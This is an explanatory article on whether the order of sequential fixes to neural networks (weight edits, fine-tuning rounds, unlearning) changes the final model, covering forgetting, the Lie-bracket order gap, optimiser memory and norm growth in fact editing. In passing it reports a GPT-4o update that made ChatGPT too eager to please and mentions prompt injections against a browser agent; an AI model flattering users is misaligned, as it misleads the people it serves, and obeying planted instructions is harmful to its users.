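# Does the order in which a model's failures are fixed change the final result?

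## What does it mean to fix a model's failures one after another?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing it through layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights determine what the network does. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of weights. Users find failures in these models, such as an outdated fact, a private address that the model repeats on request, or a malicious instruction that it obeys. Developers fix these failures one after another by changing the existing model's weights each time, and they rarely build a new model for each failure. For each kind of change, it is an open question whether making the same changes in a different order would produce the same model, and experiments can test this.

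### Training and its stages

Training sets the weights. A developer chooses a loss, which is a number that measures how far the model's outputs lie from the desired ones on a set of examples. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. It moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. One such move is a gradient step,

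θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Take a model with a single weight, currently 1, and a loss of (θ − 3)². The gradient there is −4, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. The next step starts from 1.4 and uses the gradient at 1.4, which is −3.2. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, treat training as a dynamical system, a process whose next state follows from its present one. Seen this way, order could well matter, because each correction acts on whatever weights the earlier ones left behind.

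Large models are trained in several stages, each with its own data and objective. In pretraining, the model acquires broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text or other content. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Preference optimisation pushes the model toward responses that a judge scores higher. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this judge is a human or a small model trained to predict human taste. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and is rewarded for good ones, such as solutions to mathematics problems that a program can check. The stages overlap, and preference optimisation is often a form of reinforcement learning. "Fine-tuning" without "supervised" means any further training of a model that already works.

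### Kinds of fix

A fix is any change a developer makes to a model to remove a known failure. Fixes vary widely in size. A weight edit replaces a single fact. In an example from *O-Edit* (Cai and Cao, 2024), an editing method calculates a change to one of the model's weight matrices so that the prompt "The president of the US is" produces a new name. The change should leave answers to unrelated questions as they were.

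Other failures are too diffuse to fix with an edit, so developers run a round of training on the failure cases. In December 2025 OpenAI shipped a security update for the agent in its web browser, Atlas, after an automated search for weaknesses uncovered a new class of prompt injections (instructions planted in the material an agent reads). The update included a model newly put through adversarial training (training on attacks) and stronger safeguards around that model.

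In unlearning, a developer changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data, perhaps because the data are private or taught the model something wrong. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to failures in general. The method starts from a "failure set" of inputs the deployed model got wrong. It looks for the training examples that contributed most to those errors, then updates the weights to erase their influence. A repair counts as successful if the model improves on the failure set and on similar future cases while performing about the same elsewhere.

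One reason to fix a model instead of retraining it from scratch without the bad data is cost. Tanno and colleagues add that randomness in training can make the retrained model drastically different from the one the developer wanted to repair, so that it loses other properties worth keeping. A fix is supposed to be local, but it often isn't, and this causes most of the trouble with sequences of fixes.

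### Why fixes arrive in sequence

The simplest reason to fix failures one after another is that nobody knows them all in advance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers alternate between post-training (the stages after pretraining) and testing until the model meets their specifications. After release, they collect feedback and update the model further, often by continued fine-tuning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that production systems rarely go through the pipeline only once, since developers keep revising the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models that score the outputs.

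The fixes can also come from different people. One developer may pretrain a model and another fine-tune it, and the second then has little control over the earlier training. Within a company, teams may prepare changes in parallel. In May 2025, OpenAI published an account of an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. It wrote that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, and that each often combined many minor training adjustments that staff had tested independently. Testing adjustments separately doesn't show how they behave together, which requires a test of the combined model. The account also says that post-training starts from a pretrained base model. A developer who returns to the base model for each update can apply the fixes in any order, but one who always continues from the latest weights has to keep the order in which the failures were found.

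Going back also requires the old data, which may be gone. In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, Bell and Lawrence (2022) mention privacy rules that limit how long an organisation may keep data, and the computing power needed to retrain on everything. In sequential editing, the setting Cai and Cao study, each edit starts from the model that the last edit produced. The editing method has no access to the earlier edits, but the model is supposed to retain them.

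### Forgetting, interference and the order gap

Researchers knew long before language models that training a network on something new can erase what it learned earlier. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition problems that involve the number one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it had mastered them, they trained it on the corresponding problems with the number two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers to the old problems fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of the new training, and to 1% five rounds later. After 15 rounds the network could answer none of them. McCloskey and Cohen named the phenomenon catastrophic interference. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget some of the first list, but they forget it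 gradually.

French traces the problem to the shared weights that make such networks useful. A network that has learned a set of patterns has found weights that work for all of them. Training on new patterns changes those weights, and nothing in the new loss preserves performance on the old patterns. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on two conflicting lists together instead of in turn, it learned both, so the failure came from training in sequence rather than from a lack of capacity. Modern models have the same weakness. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, identifies forgetting of general knowledge as the main risk when developers continue pretraining on new text.

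Researchers use "forgetting" to mean the loss of an earlier skill or fix through later training, and call it catastrophic when it is severe. Interference is broader and covers any effect of one fix on the behaviour that another fix was meant to secure. It can be harmful or helpful, and it need not be mutual. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, fine-tuned language models on mixtures of exercises generated from neuroscience papers. In a model with 32 billion weights, replacing an average exercise type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require several facts at once, by 5.3 percentage points. Adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Because the exercises in these mixtures were shuffled together, the result shows that interference can occur even when exercise types are not trained one after another.

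Path dependence means that the final model depends on the route training took, not only on the data and fixes it received. The order of the fixes is part of that route. To measure its effect, a researcher applies the same fixes in different orders and compares the results. The difference, in weights or in a score, is the order gap. For two fixes A and B, *Commutator Memory* (2026) writes the gap in weights as θ_AB − θ_BA, where θ_AB is the weights after A and then B, and θ_BA is the weights after B and then A.

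### Three meanings of "final result"

An order gap in the weights is the easiest kind to find but the hardest to interpret. If an engineer swaps two units in the same layer of a network, together with all their connections, many weights change places but the network still computes exactly the same function. Mutlu (2026) points out in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* that, because of such symmetries, weights can differ substantially between networks that do nearly the same thing. A small distance between weights does not guarantee similar behaviour either. French describes "weight cliffs", regions where even a small change in the weights radically disrupts what the network had learned.

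Most developers care about measured behaviour, such as the share of edited facts that a model reproduces, its accuracy on mathematics, or how often it refuses harmful requests. An order gap in these measurements has a clear practical meaning, but it covers only the behaviours that somebody tested.

Models with similar test scores can also respond differently to further training. In early research on forgetting, Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, retrained networks that had apparently lost everything they had learned. The networks often relearned the old material very quickly, which showed that some trace of the earlier training remained despite the low test scores. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave copies of one language model different text in the last portion of pretraining and then identical supervised fine-tuning. A copy that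 had ended on safety material and a copy that had ended on ordinary web text scored within about one point of each other. The same preference optimisation then cut the web copy's refusals of harmful requests by 32 points and the safety copy's by 24. The two copies were trained on different material, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order, but it does show that similar test scores are not enough to establish that two models are equivalent starting points for the next fix.

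### How an experiment can isolate order

A controlled test trains two copies of the same model on the same fixes, with the same amount of training, and varies only the order. The test needs to be repeated with different random seeds, the numbers that control chance in training, because two runs with the same fixes in the same order will differ somewhat if their seeds differ. The difference between orders has to be distinguishable from this variation.

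Bell and Lawrence made this comparison with small networks that classified striped images. They generated 14 sets of six tasks and trained three networks on each: a baseline, a control with the same task order and a new seed, and a network with a new seed and a new order. They recorded average accuracy at the end and average forgetting, which is the mean drop on each task from its best accuracy to its last. A new seed alone changed average forgetting by 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average accuracy by 0.05. A new order changed both by significantly more. In a separate test with three tasks, swapping the last two changed forgetting by 0.11 and accuracy by 0.06. Repeats matter because that 0.06 is hardly larger than the 0.05 that a new seed produced in the longer sequences, so a single pair of runs could not have distinguished the effect of order from the effect of the seed.

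Part of the seed noise comes from the order of the training examples. In pretraining, the seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the examples, and comparisons in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggest that the order may introduce somewhat more variation than the weights. Runs that begin from the same trained model share most or all of their initial weights, so the seed mainly changes how examples are shuffled within each fix. The experiment tests whether swapping whole fixes has a larger effect than reshuffling the examples within them.

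Siboni and Rostami applied a strict version of the design to language models. They trained each model on two types of exercise in consecutive blocks, once in each order, keeping the examples, number of steps and seeds the same. Three seeds per order allowed them to detect gaps of about two percentage points. Putting definitions after critiques of research methods raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.6 points compared with the reverse order. Putting definitions after multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy on causal explanations by 5.5 points. Five of the eight pairs they tried on a model with 4 billion weights showed no gap distinguishable from zero, though with three seeds they could have missed a small one. The gap can also depend on how the learning rate is set, because developers usually vary it during training, so a block's position affects the size of its steps. With a constant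 learning rate, the 9.6-point gap grew to 15.1 points.

When networks forget earlier training, the most recent task can dominate. Mutlu warns that a network trained on A and then B may differ from one trained on B and then A simply for this reason. One remedy is to follow both orders with the same final training and see which differences remain. Whether to do so depends on the question. For a developer who will release the model straight after the last fix, the recency effect is part of the order gap, because it will be present in the released model.

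Many studies of sequential fixes apply a long series of fixes in only one order and measure how far the scores fall. Cai and Cao, for example, tested an early editing method, ROME, on a language model with 7 billion weights. Its reliability score, which reflects how well the edits took hold, was 0.72 after 200 edits, 0.30 after 500 and 0.28 after 1,000. This is strong evidence that edits accumulate damage, but it is not evidence of an order effect. If each edit added a fixed matrix of numbers to the weights, the total would grow with every edit and might well ruin the model, but it would be the same in any order, so the order gap would be zero. In practice, the method computes each edit from the current weights, so the size of the gap has to be measured by running the same 1,000 edits in several orders.

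An unchanged average can also hide an effect of order. If one network learns the ones and then the twos, it might keep only the twos, while a network that learns them in reverse might keep only the ones. Both would then get 17 of the 32 different sums right, so the average would show no difference, but the only sums both networks get right would be those that belong to both sets.

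## Why can the same fixes in a different order give a different model?

Order matters when each fix depends on the weights the previous fix produced. A model with two weights is enough to show this, and the same reasoning leads to a formula for the order gap of two training steps.

### An example with two weights

The weights, x and y, both start at 0. Fix A requires x = 1, fix B requires x + y = 0, and the developer always makes the smallest change that satisfies the current fix. On a graph, the settings that satisfy a fix form a line, and the smallest change moves the model to the nearest point on that line. This move is called a projection.

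If A is fixed first, the model moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0). There x + y = 1, but B requires 0. The smallest correction subtracts 0.5 from each weight, which moves the model to (0.5, −0.5). B now holds, but x has fallen from 1 to 0.5, giving A a squared error of 0.25.

If B comes first, it changes nothing, because the starting weights already satisfy it. A then moves the model to (1, 0), where x + y is 1 instead of 0, giving a squared error of 1 on B. In both orders, the later fix holds in full and damages the earlier one. Applying B first does more damage, and it damages a behaviour that was correct before either fix.

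The two fixes are compatible, since (1, −1) satisfies both. Alternating A and B approaches that point, halving the error in x each round. A single pass in either order does not reach it.

Suppose instead that B had required y = −1. Then A changes only x, B changes only y, and both orders end at (1, −1). The two lines meet at a right angle, so the shortest path to one runs parallel to the other. The original lines meet at 45 degrees, so each projection moves the model off the line it was on.

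The order gap also disappears if the developer computes both changes from the starting weights and adds them. A contributes (1, 0), B contributes (0, 0), and the sum is (1, 0) in either order. But B is still broken at (1, 0), so removing the order gap does not by itself remove the interference.

### The order gap of two gradient steps

A gradient step on A moves the weights, so a step on B that follows it uses a different gradient of B's loss than it would have used at the starting weights. Calculating the order gap requires knowing how fast the gradients change as the weights move.

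For a single weight, that rate is the curvature of the loss. For many weights, the rates form a square table called the Hessian, written H. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as weight j grows. Multiplying H by a small change in the weights approximates the resulting change in the gradient.

Let both orders start from weights θ₀, and let g_A, g_B, H_A and H_B be the gradients and Hessians of the two losses at θ₀. A step on A moves the weights by −η g_A. This changes B's gradient from g_B to about g_B − η H_B g_A. The step on B then ends at

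θ_AB = θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A + O(η³).

Exchanging the two letters gives the endpoint of the reverse order:

θ_BA = θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_A g_B + O(η³).

The first three terms are identical and cancel in the difference, which leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA = η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³).

The term O(η³) is a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the learning rate. Halving a small learning rate therefore cuts the leading gap to a quarter and the remainder to about an eighth. The expression H_B g_A − H_A g_B is the Lie bracket of the two update directions, a standard tool of differential geometry. The derivation needs smooth losses, so *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) assumes that they are three times differentiable and that their Hessians do not change abruptly near θ₀.

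We can check the formula by hand on a model with a single weight that starts at 0. Fix A has the loss (θ − 1)²/2, which pulls the weight towards 1, and fix B has the loss (θ + 1)²/2, which pulls it towards −1. The starting gradients are −1 for A and +1 for B, and both curvatures are 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step on A moves the weight to 0.1. B's gradient there is 1.1 instead of 1, so the step on B subtracts 0.11 and the weight ends at −0.01. In the reverse order, it ends at +0.01. The formula gives 0.01 × (1 × (−1) − 1 × 1) = −0.02, which is exactly the difference between the two results because these losses have constant curvature and leave no remainder.

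In real networks the curvature varies, so the formula is only approximate. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) found that the gap for a small image classifier was 12% smaller than predicted at a learning rate of 0.1, and 0.1% smaller at a learning rate of 0.003.

The formula also holds in language models. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, took one gradient step on each of two tasks, in both orders. They drew the pairs from three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The seven models had between 160 million and 7 billion weights, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. A full Hessian would have been far too large to store, but a program can compute the products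 H_B g_A and H_A g_B without building one. When the measurement and the prediction used the same examples, the median ratio of the measured gap to the predicted gap was 1.002.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko expressed the gap as a share of the total distance the weights moved. The learning rate at which this share reached 10% ranged from about 0.00002 to 0.05 across models and pairs of tasks. Even within one model, this learning rate could differ fifteenfold between pairs. In 15 of 41 combinations, the gap reached 10% while the model's loss still responded almost linearly to a single update. So a developer who finds that one fix has a predictable effect can't conclude that two such fixes can be swapped without changing the result. When the researchers trained all the weights of three smaller models instead of the LoRA weights, the bracket was typically four times larger relative to the step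 size, and in one case 60 times larger.

### When the gap vanishes

The leading term is zero when H_B g_A equals H_A g_B. This happens when two fixes depend on separate weights, as x = 1 and y = −1 do, because neither step changes the other's gradient. It also happens when both fixes pull a single weight to the same value with different strengths. For the losses (θ − 1)²/2 and (θ − 1)², both products equal 2(θ − 1), and the order makes no difference.

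Checking whether two fixes' gradients point in opposite directions can miss pairs whose order matters. In the two-weight example, the fixes can be written as the losses (x − 1)²/2 for A and (x + y)²/2 for B. At (0, 0), B is already satisfied, so its gradient is zero and the check finds no conflict. Yet the bracket is (−1, −1), because the step on A gives B an error, which B's step then corrects by partly undoing A's. The two projections left a gap of (−0.5, −0.5), which points in the same direction because repeated small gradient steps on these losses lead to exactly the points that the projections reach.

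Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, notes that if the bracket is zero everywhere and not just at the starting point, the two gradient flows commute, meaning that following one and then the other gives the same result in either order. A gradient flow is the path that training would take with infinitely small steps. For steps of ordinary size, as Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko point out, a zero bracket removes only the leading term of the order gap, and a smaller gap can remain.

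### How a tiny gap becomes a large one

A fix usually takes many steps, and the order gap can grow faster than the number of steps, so it may not be negligible even with a learning rate of 0.00001, where η² is one ten-billionth. Suppose a developer takes k steps on A and then k steps on B. The steps on A move the weights about k times as far as one step would, so they change B's gradient about k times as much. B's training then applies the changed gradient k times, so the gap grows roughly with the square of k as long as the total movement is small.

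The one-weight example shows both this early growth and where it ends. The learning rate is again 0.1.

| Steps on each fix | A then B ends at | B then A ends at | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.02 |
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.17 | 0.34 |
| 10 | −0.42 | +0.42 | 0.85 |
| 20 | −0.77 | +0.77 | 1.54 |
| 50 | −0.99 | +0.99 | 1.98 |
| To convergence | −1 | +1 | 2 |

Training to convergence makes the gap a hundred times larger than it was after one step. By then each fix has moved the weight all the way to its own target, so the earlier fix has no remaining effect. Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025) describe the general case in *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*, treating each update as a map from the current weights to new ones. If one map sends every input to a point x₀ and another sends every input to y₀, the endpoint depends only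 on which map is applied last. Less extreme updates can have a similar effect near a minimum, where each step shrinks the distance between any two starting points by some factor. In the table that factor is 0.9 per step, so 50 steps on B leave only half a per cent of any earlier difference.

Training seldom erases the effect of a large network's starting point so completely, because many weight settings satisfy the same fix. In the two-weight example, every point on the line x + y = 0 satisfies B, and the point where B's training stops depends on where A's training left the weights. The last fix holds in both orders, but everything else about the model can differ.

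### Does the bracket explain forgetting?

Dherin arrived at the bracket by asking what two consecutive gradient steps on different tasks really minimise. He used backward error analysis, a method that looks for a smooth path ending where the actual steps end and then works out which loss that path descends. For two steps with learning rate h, most of the answer is a modified loss,

L₁ + L₂ + (h/4)‖∇L₁‖² + (h/4)‖∇L₂‖².

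The last two terms are small when the gradients are small, so they steer training towards flat regions of the loss. Dherin considers this helpful, citing evidence that flatness protects earlier tasks. But the smooth path also includes (h/2) times the Lie bracket, the only term of that size that can disturb the drift towards flat regions. He therefore conjectures that a non-zero bracket "may be linked to catastrophic forgetting". Mixed training on both tasks has a corresponding term, but it depends only on how well the two gradients align, not on curvature.

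The conjecture came with no experiments. Kwapong tested it on three standard collections of small images, each with ten classes that he split into five two-class tasks. A small network learned task A and then task B, for all 20 ordered pairs. When each task had its own outputs, forgetting was slow, and accuracy on A fell by about one percentage point on average among networks that had learned A well. When all tasks shared the same two outputs, accuracy on A fell by 19 to 35 points.

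Kwapong first compared forgetting, which is the rise in A's loss during training on B, with the order gap on A, which is the difference in A's loss between the network that learned A first and the network that learned it last. Across the runs, the rank correlation between them was 0.96 to 1.00, where 1 means that both quantities put the runs in the same order. Kwapong acknowledges that the definitions nearly guarantee this result. Both quantities start with A's final loss in the network that learned A first. Forgetting subtracts that network's loss on A just before it started on B, and the order gap subtracts the loss on A of the network that learned A last. These two losses are almost equal because both are measured when the network is near the best weights for A. In this setting, a prediction of how much a network will forget is therefore also a prediction of how much the order matters.

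The bracket may not be able to make that prediction, since the formula describes two steps and training on B took roughly 400. Kwapong averaged the bracket's size over four points in the first 20 steps. When the network had learned A well, the rank correlation between this average and the order gap in A's loss was 0.68 to 0.83. The average's correlation with the distance between the two sets of final weights was mostly lower, and in one case about zero, so a large gap in weights did not reliably mean a large gap in behaviour.

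Computing the bracket normally requires A's data, which a developer may no longer have. So when training on A ended, Kwapong saved the gradient of A's loss and the 20 directions in which that loss curved most. He compared the bracket computed from these with a simpler signal, the penalty from elastic weight consolidation, which measures how far each weight has moved since A and gives more importance to the weights that mattered for A.

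| Rank correlation with forgetting | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Photographs, pretrained features | Photographs, half-learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: stored bracket | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| Slow: simpler penalty | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Fast: stored bracket | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Fast: simpler penalty | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The stored bracket predicted slow forgetting on well-learned tasks clearly better than the penalty did. For fast forgetting, it did worse than the penalty or tied with it. When forgetting is fast, the weights move far from the point where the summary was made, and the saved curvature no longer describes A's loss at the new position. A bracket computed from A's actual data still reached 0.69 on the digits and 0.81 on the photographs with pretrained features, so much of the stored bracket's failure on fast forgetting came from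 the outdated summary.

The last column has a different explanation. Those networks learned directly from the photographs' pixels and reached only 78% accuracy on A. A's loss still had a steep slope when training on A stopped. In the slow version, its gradient was 94% as large as B's, compared with 4 to 7% for the well-learned tasks. Training on B could change A's loss by moving along this slope, and the bracket does not capture that effect. Giving a network features from a larger, pretrained model raised accuracy to 97%, and the correlation in the slow version rose from −0.12 to 0.76. The bracket could also miss this effect when a developer stops a fix early to avoid damaging the rest of a model.

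These results support a narrower version of Dherin's conjecture. The bracket helps predict forgetting, mostly through the term H_A g_B, which measures how a step on B changes A's gradient. On the well-learned tasks, this term alone predicted forgetting about as well as the whole bracket. But the networks had at most about 270,000 weights, and the bracket did best in a case where accuracy fell by about one point.

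### Limits of a local formula

The bracket describes the effect of order only near the weights where it is computed, so it becomes less informative as training moves away from them. Sweeney computed it once, at the start, for a language model with a billion weights, and used its sign to predict which order of two text sources would give the lower loss on a third. The prediction was right in 93.0% of 1,020 trials after one step on each source, in 81.5% after 20 steps on each, and in 65.3% after 50. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

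Later training can also make the effect of order harder to detect in the weights. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney trained pairs of models for one step on each of two sources, in opposite orders. Comparing the difference between their weights with the bracket correctly identified each model's training order in 66 of 72 cases. In a further test, both models in each pair trained on the same new material. The part of their difference that still pointed along the original bracket shrank to a median of 27% after four updates and 7% after sixteen. This doesn't prove that the models became alike, because their difference could have changed direction without getting smaller.

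A more troubling result comes from Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, who computed the bracket from one sample of each task and made the actual updates with another. The predicted and measured gaps then pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a median cosine of 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When they used the same examples for both, the cosine was 0.999. Their predictions of the effect on each task's loss were less accurate than predicting no effect. The test was flawed because 73 of its 120 cases required step sizes outside the range they had fixed in advance, and these figures come from the remaining 47. It was also harder than Sweeney's, which required predicting only which order would come out ahead. Even so, the result suggests that a bracket measured on one batch of failures may be a poor guide to another batch of the same kind.

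### Optimisers with memory

The derivation assumes that each step uses only the current gradient. Most language-model training uses an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) with a memory. A simple version, called momentum, keeps a running average m of past gradients and moves the weights along it:

m_new = β m + (1 − β) g,  θ_new = θ − η m_new.

With β = 0.9, a gradient enters the average at a tenth of its strength, and its share fades by a tenth with each step. In a run of two steps, the first gradient acts twice, with weights 0.1 and 0.09, and the second acts once, with weight 0.1. Swapping the fixes swaps these weights, which changes the endpoint by an amount proportional to η instead of η². Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, proves this for a general class of optimisers and confirms it on a billion-parameter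 language model. The difference due to order grew as η to the power 0.998 with momentum and 1.988 without it.

The optimizer's memory can reverse the direction of the effect. In the one-weight example, A then B ended at −0.01 without momentum, on B's side of zero. With momentum and an average that starts empty, the same order ends at +0.0089, on A's side, because B's gradient has less time to act before training stops.

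AdamW, a standard optimiser for fine-tuning, keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares. *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) uses a typical setting in which the first average loses half of an old gradient's influence in about seven steps and the second in about 700. Each training step depends on these averages as well as the weights, so two models with identical weights but different averages will diverge under the same training. This also makes the plain bracket a less accurate predictor. In Sweeney's trials, its accuracy at 20 steps per source fell from 81.5% with simple gradient steps to 57.1% with AdamW.

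How much this matters depends on how the developer runs the fixes. Under momentum with β = 0.9, the part of a fix that has not yet been applied to the weights when training stops is at most about nine steps' worth, if the gradient stays roughly constant. That could be most of a ten-step fix but is a small part of a thousand-step one. If each fix is a separate run and the optimiser's averages start empty, the fixes contribute equally to the leading term in either order, and the extra gap cancels. Sweeney cites measurements by Sevetlidis and Pavlidis in which sensitivity to order collapsed after the optimiser was reset. The gap due to curvature remains after a reset, because the second fix still starts from weights that the first has moved.

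## Does the order of edits change what a language model ends up knowing?

Edits to single facts are a good way to test whether order matters, because a formula gives the weight change for each edit. In the most widely used family of methods, locate-then-edit, that change depends on the weights left by earlier edits, so order can affect the result. In three experiments that reordered edits, scores differed greatly when a long sequence had nearly ruined the model, but only slightly when the model still worked well.

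### How an editing method rewrites a fact

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called its hidden state. In every layer, a feed-forward network computes a vector k from the hidden state, multiplies k by a weight matrix W, and adds the result, Wk, to the hidden state. Locate-then-edit methods treat W as a memory, where k is a key that identifies what the text is about and v = Wk is the value the memory returns for that key.

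To find a suitable layer, researchers use causal tracing. They run the model on a factual prompt and record its hidden states. They then run it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which spoils the answer, and restore the recorded states one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. In *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025) traced 100 facts in six languages through Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights. In all six languages, restoring early layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect. The feed-forward networks there contributed more than attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens.

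Suppose a developer wants to change the model's answer to "The twin city of Lyon is" from Beirut to Manila. (This example comes from CounterFact, a collection of about 22,000 mostly invented facts for testing editors.) The method reads the key k at the last token of "Lyon". It then leaves the weights alone and searches by gradient descent for a value v_new that would make the model answer "Manila". Finally, it changes W so that k returns v_new, while the outputs for other keys change as little as possible. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, computes this change as

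ΔW = (v_new − v_old)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Here v_old = Wk is the value the memory returns for k before the edit, and C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of ordinary text. C is large in the directions where ordinary keys are large, so multiplying by C⁻¹ makes the change smaller in those directions. The update is rank-one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Multiplying ΔW by k cancels the fraction and leaves v_new − v_old, so the edited memory returns exactly v_new for k.

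The same formula gives the side effects. For any other key q, the output moves by

ΔW q = (v_new − v_old) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The fraction on the right measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 1 if q equals k, in which case q receives the whole change, and 0 if the keys have no overlap as C defines it. For most pairs of keys, it is in between.

MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. It balances fitting the new values against preserving the old outputs, so it does not require an exact match to every new value.

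### Why the next edit starts from an altered matrix

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes a sequence of edits as W_n = W_{n−1} + ΔW_n. Each ΔW_n depends on the earlier edits, because the method computes v_old from W_{n−1} and searches for v_new in the already edited model. When a method changes several layers, editing one layer also changes the keys that reach the layers above it.

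The two-weight example from the previous section is a small case of this formula. Suppose we treat the weights (x, y) as a matrix with one row and set C to the identity matrix. Fix A, which requires x = 1, is then an edit with key (1, 0) and value 1. Fix B, which requires x + y = 0, is an edit with key (1, 1) and value 0. After A, the matrix returns 1 for B's key, so B has to lower that output by 1. The overlap fraction is one half, so A's output falls by 0.5, just as it did when we projected the weights onto the line. If the keys had been perpendicular and the target values fixed in advance, the two edits would have given the same result in either order.

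The formula also implies that early edits are more exposed to interference than late ones. Each edit sets the value for its own key from the current matrix, so it corrects any drift that earlier edits caused there, but nothing corrects the drift that later edits cause. In a sequence of 1,000 edits, the 999 later ones can all disturb the first, so the order could affect which edited facts the model retains.

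### Growing weights

Liu and colleagues trace the collapse of long editing sequences to a feedback loop between the weights and the new values. They measure the size of the matrix by its squared norm, ‖W‖², the sum of the squares of all its entries. With C again set to the identity, each edit changes the squared norm as follows:

‖W_n‖² = ‖W_{n−1}‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖².

An edit increases the matrix's norm whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces. In the two-weight example, edit A replaces 0 with 1, which raises the squared norm from 0 to 1. Edit B replaces 1 with 0 for a key of squared length 2, which changes the weights to (0.5, −0.5) and lowers the squared norm to 0.5.

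In language models, the new value is usually longer. Liu and colleagues found that the average squared lengths of both values rose roughly in a straight line with ‖W‖², and that the line for new values was steeper. Key lengths hardly changed. Each edit therefore multiplies the expected squared norm by about

R = 1 + K(s_new − s_old),

where s_new and s_old are the slopes of the two lines and K is the average of 1/‖k‖². Because R is greater than 1, growth compounds like interest on a debt. During MEMIT editing of Llama 3 and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, the logarithm of the norm did rise almost linearly with the number of edits, and editing success fell as the norm rose.

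Growth in the edited matrix affects much more than the edited facts. Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 unrelated factual prompts through a model after 100 MEMIT edits and again after 500. The edited layer's outputs drifted further from their original range as edits accumulated, so the layers above received inputs unlike those they were trained on. On Llama 3, scores on standard language tests fell to near zero within the first few thousand edits for the four editors tested without the remedy Liu and colleagues propose.

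Their remedy, norm anchoring, shows that norm growth is a cause of the collapse. Before each edit, it rescales the new value to a fixed length, the typical one from 1,000 trial edits on the original model, without changing the value's direction. Under the recursion, the norm should then stay bounded because new values can no longer grow with the matrix. On Llama 3, MEMIT's score first fell to 60 or below after 400 edits without anchoring and after 1,500 with it. AlphaEdit, which confines each change to a null space, collapsed at 4,000 edits without anchoring and did not collapse within the test's 20,877 edits with it. Weaker edits don't explain the gain, since MEMIT scored 88.5 without anchoring and 89.2 with it when each of 1,000 facts was installed alone in a fresh model.

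Compounding also makes order matter, although Liu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion from their formula. Each edit multiplies what earlier edits added to the squared norm by about R. If R were 1.01, an addition from the first of 300 edits would grow about twentyfold by the end, while the same addition from the last edit would not grow. A sequence that starts with the edits that have the longest new values should therefore reach a dangerous norm sooner.

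The order of edits can still matter when the matrix's norm stays stable. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) multiply the matrix by a rotation or reflection instead of adding to it, which leaves its norm unchanged. But in three or more dimensions, swapping the order of two rotations generally changes the result.

### Edits that share a subject

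Locate-then-edit methods read the key at the last token of the subject, so two facts about the same person have nearly the same key. The overlap fraction is then close to 1, and the second edit replaces almost all of the value that the first installed. The search for the second value starts from the current value, which already encodes the first fact, but it can lose that fact because the loss measures only whether the model gives the second answer.

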